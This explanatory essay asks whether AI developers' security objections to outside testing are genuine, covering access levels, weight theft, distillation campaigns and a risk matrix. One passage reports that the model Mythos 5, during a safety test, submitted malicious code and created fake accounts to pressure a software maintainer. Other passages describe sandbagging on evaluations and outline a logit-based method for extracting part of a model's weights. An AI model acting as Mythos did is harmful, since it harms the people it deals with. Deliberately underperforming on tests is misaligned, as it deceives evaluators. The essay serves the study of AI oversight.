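# Are AI developers' security objections to outside testing genuine or a pretext?

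## What do outside testers ask for, and what do AI developers object to?

Outside testing is the examination of an AI model by people who do not work for the company that built it. The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Testing before release matters most, because the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Much of this testing is voluntary, so a developer can refuse, delay or narrow it. Developers who do so usually cite security, saying that an outsider might steal the model, leak its secrets or put it to harmful use. Critics suspect that developers sometimes cite security to avoid scrutiny. Judging these objections requires knowing what testers ask for, since the same security concern can be reasonable for one request and weak for another.

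### Who tests, and what a test is for

Some testers are government bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, and since 2025 its mandate has centred on national security. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing later. In September 2026 it was testing Mythos 5, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had caused concern, and had already received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos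 AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Private organisations do much of the rest. METR measures how much substantial general-purpose work a model can do. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those its developer intended. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Developers often pay these groups. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result.

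Tests provide evidence on specific questions, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards withstand a skilled attacker. They do not certify a model as safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote before it took its present name in February 2025, says the science is too young for that. A slower and more expensive kind of test, the human uplift study, compares people who do a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search. State testers can also use secret knowledge of real threats to design tests, which private testers mostly cannot.

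Some outside testing doesn't require access to the model. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes between checking a developer's own tests and running new tests with the outsider's own methods. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An outsider can do some of the checking from documents. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone may download, it asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments instead of repeating them. OpenAI said this was because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure to run such experiments. So a developer may openly limit a test for a reason unrelated to security.

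### What testers ask for

Most disputes about access are about where the model's weights are kept. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines and remove its refusals, without the developer's involvement. With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's machines and the tester sends requests over a network, so the developer can monitor or block them.

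AISI's published list of what it needs is demanding but does not include a copy of the weights. The institute asks for the version of the model that customers will get and a helpful-only version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off. It asks for fine-tuning (further training on examples the tester chooses) through the developer's interface, and for regular technical talks in which the developer's staff would share their internal results.

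Testers ask for a helpful-only model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals hide what a model can do. If the public version declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it is unable to or only refusing. If it is able to, a criminal may later find a phrasing that gets past the refusal.

Outside testers also ask for enough time. AISI's quickest automated tests take a few days to run, while its deepest tests, which involve expert attackers and sometimes human studies, can take several weeks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude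 Sonnet 4.5. The paper lists supervision by the developer's staff and a possible delay to the launch as the main drawbacks of a longer testing period. Security alone is therefore a poor explanation for a short one.

### Three depths of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, each combining a depth of access to the model with an amount of background information. Outsiders who get neither before release fall below all three levels. They must test the commercial product, whose safeguards and usage limits obscure what the model can do, and their findings come too late to affect the release.

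At the lowest level, black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Charnock and colleagues also include access to the helpful-only model, snapshots from different points in training, the power to disable filters, and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). A tester at this level can discover pathogen knowledge that refusals would hide from users of the public product.

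Grey-box access adds partial access to the model's internals, letting the tester fine-tune the model and see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word-fragment. If a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in 500 attempts, a tester who asks 50 times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.998 to the power of 50) of never seeing it, whereas the log-probabilities would show the one-in-500 chance directly. Fine-tuning probably matters more, because further training may bring out a harmful ability that no prompt has. A black-box tester would miss that ability and rate the model as less capable than a determined attacker could make it.

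With white-box access, the tester can read and alter everything. That includes the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes a text, and the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the result. This access might catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. If the model's written reasoning shows no sign of sandbagging, a tester with grey-box access can easily take the poor score at face value. Probes on the activations may reveal knowledge that the model's answers didn't show. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside testers had tried such methods on openly available models but not on any closed commercial model. Objections to white-box testing therefore concerned a practice that hardly anyone had tried yet. The same researchers judge grey-box access to be "clearly within reach"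 for developers already.

The boundaries between the levels are not settled. Hurel and colleagues adopt the scheme but move the raw chain of thought down to the grey-box level. That fits practice better, since OpenAI reported in 2025 that several testers had received the raw chain of thought. But the same concession can look generous or routine depending on which version of the scheme one uses.

Depth measures how far into the model a tester can see, which is easy to confuse with how much harm the tester could do or whether the tester has a copy of the weights. A helpful-only model is dangerous even when the tester sees only its answers. White-box access can be given through an interface that lets the tester inspect activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

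### Four kinds of objection

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the conflict in set notation. Let P be the information that a model's owner wants to keep private and R the information that an evaluator requires. If the two sets overlap (P ∩ R ≠ ∅), the parties have a privacy problem, and the problem is mutual if the evaluator also holds private information that the owner wants. AISI is such an evaluator, since it asks developers not to log its tests. Developers' reasons for guarding P fall into four kinds, and the public record of who has voiced them is incomplete.

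The simplest objection is that the weights could be stolen. This is a strong objection to giving testers a copy of the weights, because the copy is only as safe as the machine the tester keeps it on. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model in the tens of millions of dollars and add that companies and governments increasingly treat weight security as a matter of national security. The objection is weak against remote queries, because a model's answers do not contain its weights. It is somewhat stronger against white-box access, because activations and gradients could help a skilled tester reconstruct parts of the model and, at the extreme, the weights. Charnock and colleagues think remote interfaces or on-site work would reduce that risk.

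These arguments all come from scholars. Hurel and colleagues, who had Google's support and whose workshops included people from the leading developers, describe the compromise of models as a core concern of AI companies. But no developer is known to have given the risk of theft by testers as its reason for refusing them. Developers may have said so in private correspondence, where they would be most likely to say it.

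The objection that testing could leak trade secrets is better documented. OpenAI writes that it wants testers to publish "without compromising confidential information or intellectual property", and it reviews and approves their publications beforehand. In the contract excerpts it has released, confidential information includes the outputs of any model version not yet public. A helpful-only version may never become public, so on a plain reading a tester needs OpenAI's permission to publish what that version did, even after the ordinary product is on sale. The Frontier Model Forum, which gives the industry's collective view, warns that exactly replicating a developer's tests may be infeasible where they rely on "company-sensitive IP" or on infrastructure the developer cannot share securely.

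This objection becomes much stronger at the grey-box level, where a tester can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its internal layers. Testers who serve several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. At the black-box level, the risk is distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. Any customer can attempt this once a model is on general sale, so the risk matters mainly for unreleased models and for those, like Mythos 5, that only approved partners may use. Documents about training data or safeguards can also leak, whatever access the tester has to the model.

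Objections based on trade secrets are hard to classify as either security or commercial concerns, because a leak that would help an attacker would often help a competitor too. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" when it left architectural details out of its GPT-4 technical report.

The worry about espionage or legal compulsion by the tester's government depends less on what the tester sees than on whom the tester answers to. A state could use its testing body to study a foreign company's technology, or order a private tester within its borders to hand over what it had learned. The worry applies at every level of access, because even black-box queries to a helpful-only model might show a government which attacks the model can carry out, and deeper access would also reveal the model's design. AISI describes code names for companies, named lists of staff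 and a need-to-know rule, which guard against leaks to outsiders but would do little against a demand from its own government.

Again, no statement from a developer has been found. Hurel and colleagues discuss state-sponsored actors who might exploit a tester's access, but their study covers only testing by companies and independent researchers, not by government regulators. The objection that would best explain treating a foreign government's testers differently therefore has the least published support.

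The last concern is misuse of a dangerous model, which applies almost fully even to black-box access. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious tester who uses a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack. Fine-tuning at the grey-box level adds to the risk, because criminals could use the tester's training examples and methods for bypassing safeguards if they leaked. AISI concedes that an evaluator's work may produce a more dangerous system than the one it received. Testing can also be dangerous without a malicious tester. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that during an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though it caused no real-world harm.

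OpenAI comes close to stating this objection. By default it gives testers the models it intends for the public, and it supplies helpful-only versions when an evaluation needs them, on the condition of "strict security measures". It does not say what the measures are meant to prevent, though it defines helpful-only models as ones that answer any request, even a harmful one. Like its statements on intellectual property, these come from a description of how the company grants access, so they are good evidence that it has this worry but rather weak evidence that it has ever refused anyone because of it.

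### Four possible verdicts

Suppose a developer declines to give AISI a copy of its model's weights and cites the risk of theft. The objection is genuine if the developer declined because it feared theft, even if that fear was exaggerated.

The security objection is a pretext if something else drove the decision, such as the prospect of an embarrassing finding just before a launch. The risk of theft may still be real, because a copy of the model on someone else's server is a hazard whatever the developer's motives. A company that would have refused anyway can therefore cite that risk accurately. Neither proof of the danger nor a weak argument for it establishes whether the developer objects in good faith.

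The verdict is mixed when a real security concern and another interest both influenced the decision. Objections about trade secrets are more likely than the others to get this verdict, for the reason already given. People within a large company may also support the same refusal for different reasons.

A government may also force a developer to refuse access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models, and that ENISA lost access. Because the government imposed this refusal, the question of pretext applies to the government rather than to Anthropic. The order was the reason access stopped, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without it, since a developer may welcome such an order.

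Government requests are harder to interpret than orders. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and that this was standing policy for every new frontier model. The official was claiming the right to test first and mentioned no threat from early British testing. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

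Developers sometimes give no reason for excluding an outside tester. Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 that same month without explaining why, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). When a developer hasn't stated a reason, there is no pretext to expose, and one can only investigate its motive.

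## How real is the threat of theft and espionage?

A developer that cites theft as a reason to keep testers out assumes that its model is worth stealing and that somebody is trying to steal it. The evidence for both assumptions is good, though uneven. Since 2022, people have taken chip designs, internal discussions and millions of model answers from American AI companies. None of these cases involved the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private), and nobody has publicly proved that a foreign government directed any of them.

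### What a thief would gain

Weights are valuable because they are the product of nearly everything a developer spends on making a model. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief with a copy of the weights would pay only the running cost. The thief would also need the architecture, the plan of how the network's parts fit together, but RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights and thinks a thief might work it out from the weights.

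The theft is also irreversible. A company can't disable a copied file the way it can change a stolen password or close a fraudulent customer's account. If the thief posts the file online, anyone can download it.

A stolen copy also runs without most of its safeguards. The thief can remove the model's refusals and escapes the filters and abuse monitoring, which run on the developer's servers. This matters more as models become better at hacking. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a committee of the US Congress in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used AI agents at every stage of a cyberattack, from scouting a target to removing its data. If such a group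 had its own copy of a leading model, no provider could notice what it was doing or cut it off.

The value of stolen weights falls with time. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. A Chinese company that stole a leading model would therefore gain roughly seven months, since its own work would probably have caught up by then. The loss is greatest for unreleased models, which are the ones pre-release testers ask to see.

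### How well developers protect the weights

RAND's 2024 study is still the usual starting point for judging a developer's defences. It lists 38 ways to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The researchers included a method if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully against any digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The list therefore shows what a capable attacker could try, not how many attacks AI companies have faced.

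RAND then defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hacking organizations, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. A company at level 3 could therefore be well protected by ordinary business standards and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service that targeted it.

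These judgements came largely from RAND's interviews with 32 experts, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and another four had worked at one. Those 18 gave the study knowledge that outsiders lack, but their role also means the industry helped to write the standard description of the threat it faces. Six of the others were government security specialists, and RAND reports that its interviewees sometimes disagreed significantly.

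RAND concluded in 2024 that adequate protection would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". Later statements about the level of security developers have reached are rather vague. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said they were aimed chiefly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In a later report on protecting research insights, RAND wrote that the measures for its lower security levels resemble industry best practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". That is an inference from common practice, and it does not extend to the levels designed to stop states. Developers have a fair reason to say little, because a detailed account of their defences would help an attacker. But without such an account, outsiders cannot check whether a company that worries about a tester's security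 has good security of its own.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a developer can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store them. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is ten megabytes a second, copying them takes more than two days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does not protect design documents, which are tiny by comparison. RAND points out that an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it.

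### An insider at Google

The case with the best evidence involved documents of that kind. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from the company's network to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer for training and running models. The list of stolen secrets includes no model weights.

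Around June 2022, meanwhile, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 and widened the charges in February 2025. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges.

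On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's conviction on all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. He applied in late 2023, months after the uploads to his cloud account ended. Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

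The sentence was light. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria gave Ding one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The American government still treated the matter as serious, and in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

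A jury and a sceptical judge both accepted, on this evidence, that an employee had stolen AI secrets while preparing to use them at Chinese companies, so the insider threat is real. The case is much weaker evidence of state espionage, which is how officials first presented it. It also shows that a theft can require little skill when the thief already has permission to read the files.

### An intruder at OpenAI

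The *New York Times* revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the weights were apparently not exposed.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not inform the FBI. They did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined the company after the intrusion, sent the board a memo accusing OpenAI of doing too little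 to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

The hacker's theft of technical secrets from the AI company was modest, and there is no public evidence that a state was behind it. But the company kept quiet about the theft for over a year, until journalists found out. Other companies may have done the same, so there have probably been more thefts than the public knows about. A skilled intelligence service would also try to leave no trace for the company to find.

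### Customers who copy the model's abilities

The people behind the largest known campaigns against American developers opened customer accounts, so they did not need to break in. They used distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who ran large networks of false accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

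Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three in the West, accounted for less than one per cent of the total, but its requests were cleverly chosen. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as a training signal for its own model. Others gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there, which produces worked examples for teaching a model to reason.

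Anthropic said it identified the companies by comparing network addresses and the technical data attached to each request, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own systems. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are specific enough for investigators to check, but Anthropic's announcement describes the underlying records without reproducing them.

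Other developers reported similar experiences that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and used intermediaries to get around its restrictions. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model. That is far fewer than Anthropic's 16 million.

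Anthropic next made a larger accusation, against the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In a letter that Reuters saw in June, it said Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a busy programmer might easily match. This helps to explain why developers struggle to recognise distillation from any single account, so they have to look for thousands of accounts that ask similar questions about the same few skills.

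The effect of the copying is harder to determine. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure what a campaign adds to a model's abilities, and that the gain probably depends on the skill being copied and how well the copier uses the data. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April 2026 but also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A thief with the weights would have the whole model at once, whereas a distiller gets a sample of its behaviour and still has to train another model.

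### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, turned the accusations into an official warning, published jointly with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said which American models each had targeted. They said DeepSeek's campaigns began in late 2024 and accused Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

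The agencies went further than the developers. They wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, a phrase quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. They also disputed DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a leading model, arguing that it left out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers have a strong incentive to keep looking for ways to access American models.

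The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a weaker claim than direction, as The Next Web pointed out, and the agencies described even awareness as only likely.

China rejected the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited the country's progress in AI to its own strength, and the ministry urged America to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including those in America, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in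 the state-run *Global Times*, added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

Part of this reply is sound. Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Just Security considers it an open question whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets, and thinks prosecutors might do better with a charge of unauthorised access, given the false accounts. American developers also trained their models on material they took from the internet, often without permission, which makes their complaint look hypocritical to many people.

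But the American complaint was mainly about the fraudulent accounts and the evasion of bans, which neither ministry addressed in the statements that Chan and Chen and Li quote. The charge of hypocrisy also doesn't answer the practical question of whether the threat is real. A company that behaved badly in collecting its own data can still have good reason to expect that rivals will copy its model if they can.

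There is stronger evidence that the Chinese state is interested in AI abilities than that it is involved in copying them. Just Security cites research that found dozens of contracts in which the Chinese military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. Abilities that a commercial company copies could therefore reach the military even if the government never ordered the copying.

### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading model?

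RAND's 2024 study counted at least one, and possibly two, permanent leaks of models that were among the best of their day. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

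In both leaks, the company had already given copies of its model to outsiders and someone passed a copy on, so nobody had to break in at the developer. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied, so that model was never closed in the way GPT-4 or Claude is. These leaks support the narrow objection to letting a copy of the weights leave the developer's machines, but they provide little evidence about whether a thief could get weights that have never left.

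Ding took documents about hardware, the OpenAI hacker took messages, and the distillers took models' answers. Like the distillers, the unauthorised users who reached Mythos through a contractor in 2026 used a model rather than copying it. Experts consider the theft of a leading closed model's weights plausible, but none of these cases is a confirmed example. That is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might not notice such a theft or might not announce it.

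The threat of theft varies by route. Insiders have the access to do great damage, and a court has confirmed one serious case. Outside hackers have penetrated at least one leading developer but, as far as is known, did not reach the systems that hold its models. Abuse of customer accounts is by far the most frequent route, according to the developers' own figures, and it exploits a service that the developers want to sell as widely as possible.

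### How far to trust the developers' account

Most of what the public knows about distillation comes from the companies that say they are its victims. Only the developer sees every request to its model, so even a government agency probably relies partly on the developer's records. The American advisory gives the accusations official support, but it may therefore not be fully independent of them.

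The companies also have a lot to gain from the accusations. Anthropic argued in its February announcement that distillation strengthens the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported. It also wrote that people unaware of the copying would wrongly take Chinese progress as evidence that the limits had failed. By June it was asking the government for protection from Alibaba. Existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune*. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and investors had reason to ask whether rivals could cheaply copy its main product.

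Meserole's testimony is a milder example. He told Congress that he would not argue for particular policies, and his organisation, the Forum, has a rule against lobbying. He also said that any effort to protect critical infrastructure "will be ineffective without a parallel effort to address adversarial distillation". The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had all complained of distillation four months earlier.

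These claims may be true even though they serve the companies' interests. In one respect, self-interest makes them more credible, because a company that reports tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts on its service is also admitting that its controls failed. Anthropic did so twice in the year it went public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also fierce competitors, yet they described the same method within a few weeks of one another, so it is unlikely that they invented it.

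Selective disclosure is the more likely distortion. A developer has good reason to publicise an attack by a foreign rival, because it makes the developer's technology look valuable and encourages the government to help. It has much less reason to publicise a failure by its own staff or systems, and OpenAI's silence about the forum is an example. The public record therefore probably overstates China's share of the threat and understates the share that begins inside the companies.

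## How much danger does outside testing add?

Thieves want frontier models and sometimes get past developers' defences. But turning a tester away removes only the risk that tester would have added, because the developer's employees, contractors and business customers still use the same models. Judging a security objection requires a rough idea of how large that added risk is.

### The extra risk from one more tester

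Suppose n parties already have a certain kind of access to a model, and each has some probability, p₁ to pₙ, of leaking the model within a year. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A new tester who leaks with probability q raises that chance by q(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In a hypothetical case where a developer gives fifty companies access and each carries a 1 per cent risk, the total risk is 39.5 per cent. Adding an equally risky tester raises it to 40.1 per cent. At a second developer, where only staff have access and together carry a 1 per cent risk, the same tester raises the total from 1 to 1.99 per cent. The tester adds less than one percentage point in both cases, but keeping it out would roughly halve the second developer's total risk and barely change the first's. A developer that already accepts fifty such risks also needs a special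 reason to reject another of the same size.

The discount for existing users applies to leaks of the weights, because a second leak of the same file does little further harm. It doesn't apply to misuse, which can happen repeatedly. For misuse, the expected number of incidents, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, is a better measure, and a tester adds the full q to it however many others have access. A complete account would also subtract the harm that testing prevents, for instance when a tester finds a dangerous ability before release.

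These comparisons work only between people with the same kind of access. We can learn little about the risk of giving one tester a helpful-only version from the millions of customers who use a finished product. The extra risk is therefore smallest for a model on general sale, larger for an unreleased model, and largest when the tester would be the only outsider with a copy of the weights.

Models available only to approved partners fall in between. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* divides the outsiders who get access into governments, independent evaluators, and the security researchers and companies that use the models for defence. That last group can receive versions as dangerous as the ones testers ask for. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic gives some early-access partners models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and partners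 with access to Mythos 5 use it without those safeguards. Giving a tester Mythos 5 on the same terms would add to an existing group of users.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

In their May 2026 report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues mapped which kinds of access create which dangers. They drew on 39 experts through three online workshops between October and December 2025, individual consultations, and reviews of drafts in early 2026. Google supported the report, which says its views are not necessarily Google's. The workshops included both developers, who have a reason to overstate the risks, and testers, who have a reason to understate them, so the result is more credible than a list from either group alone.

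The report describes seven categories of risk:

- Model theft means acquiring a working copy of the model. Hurel and colleagues include distillation here, as well as copying the weights.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation means altering the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.
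- A jailbreak or other safety bypass gets round the model's safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure happens when somebody reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise means that an attacker obtains a tester's login details.
- Access persistence means that a tester's access still works after the test has ended, so that an attacker can exploit it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others, but they rate it too. They give a type of access a high rating for a risk if it is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access helps substantially without being the main route, and low means that it contributes little or only indirectly. Their ratings for the three types of access that matter most here are:

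| Risk | Remote queries | Fine-tuning and other changes to the model | Reading weights and other internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium | High |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Not applicable | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |
| Safety bypass | High | High | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | High |
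| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | High | Not applicable |

The medium rating for theft by remote query covers distillation and similar abuse of the interface, not copying the weights. Remote queries receive a high rating only for safety bypass, which any customer can attempt once a model is on sale.

Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as a high theft risk because somebody who can read the weights may be able to copy them. But the same rating covers reading activations through an interface, where it probably overstates the risk.

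The report gives its worst overall ratings to access that lets a tester change the model, because that access could be used to tamper with the model's behaviour. An attacker who altered the version customers use could harm all of them, but a tester who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers can't alter that version. The separate copy may still lose its safeguards, so the high ratings for safety bypass and weaponisation are still justified.

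Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, that developers and others disclose few incidents, and that their ratings are indicative. They exclude testing by government regulators, so the ratings do not directly cover AISI or CAISI. Above all, the ratings describe how much a type of access would help an attacker. They don't measure the probability that a tester is an attacker, or the extra risk when fifty other organisations have the same access.

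Most of the real cases in the report also did not arise from outside testing, and Hurel and colleagues say that their examples are "not necessarily specific to third-party evaluations". They illustrate manipulation with WormGPT, a tool for criminals built from an openly available model, so its creator needed no access to a closed one. For safety bypass they cite a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have exposed private files. Independent security researchers found that flaw, so the example supports outside scrutiny more than it counts against it.

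The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 comes closer. Hurel and colleagues say approved researchers were given the model to work on its safety and security, so they were much like outside testers. They classify the leak as accidental exposure and blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection.

### What a model's answers can reveal

Hurel and colleagues cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which security researcher Nicholas Carlini and others worked out part of a commercial model from its outputs.

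The method relies on the last step of a language model's calculation. The model multiplies a list of h internal numbers, x, by a large matrix, W, to get a score for each of the tens of thousands of word-fragments it might write next. Here h is the width of the model's layers, and the scores are s = Wx. Because every set of scores comes from the same W, all of them lie in a space of only h dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. Someone who collects more than h sets of scores can therefore find h by counting the dimensions those sets span. The same data can also be used to recover W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

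Carlini and his co-authors recovered this matrix for two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries, and showed that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main products, and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

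The method did leak weights, but only those of the last layer, so a thief could not run the model with them. In 2024 any paying customer with the right skills could have used it, so an outside tester added no risk. Because of the companies' response, giving a tester fuller log-probabilities than customers get now does add risk, so the trade-secret objection has some basis at the grey-box level.

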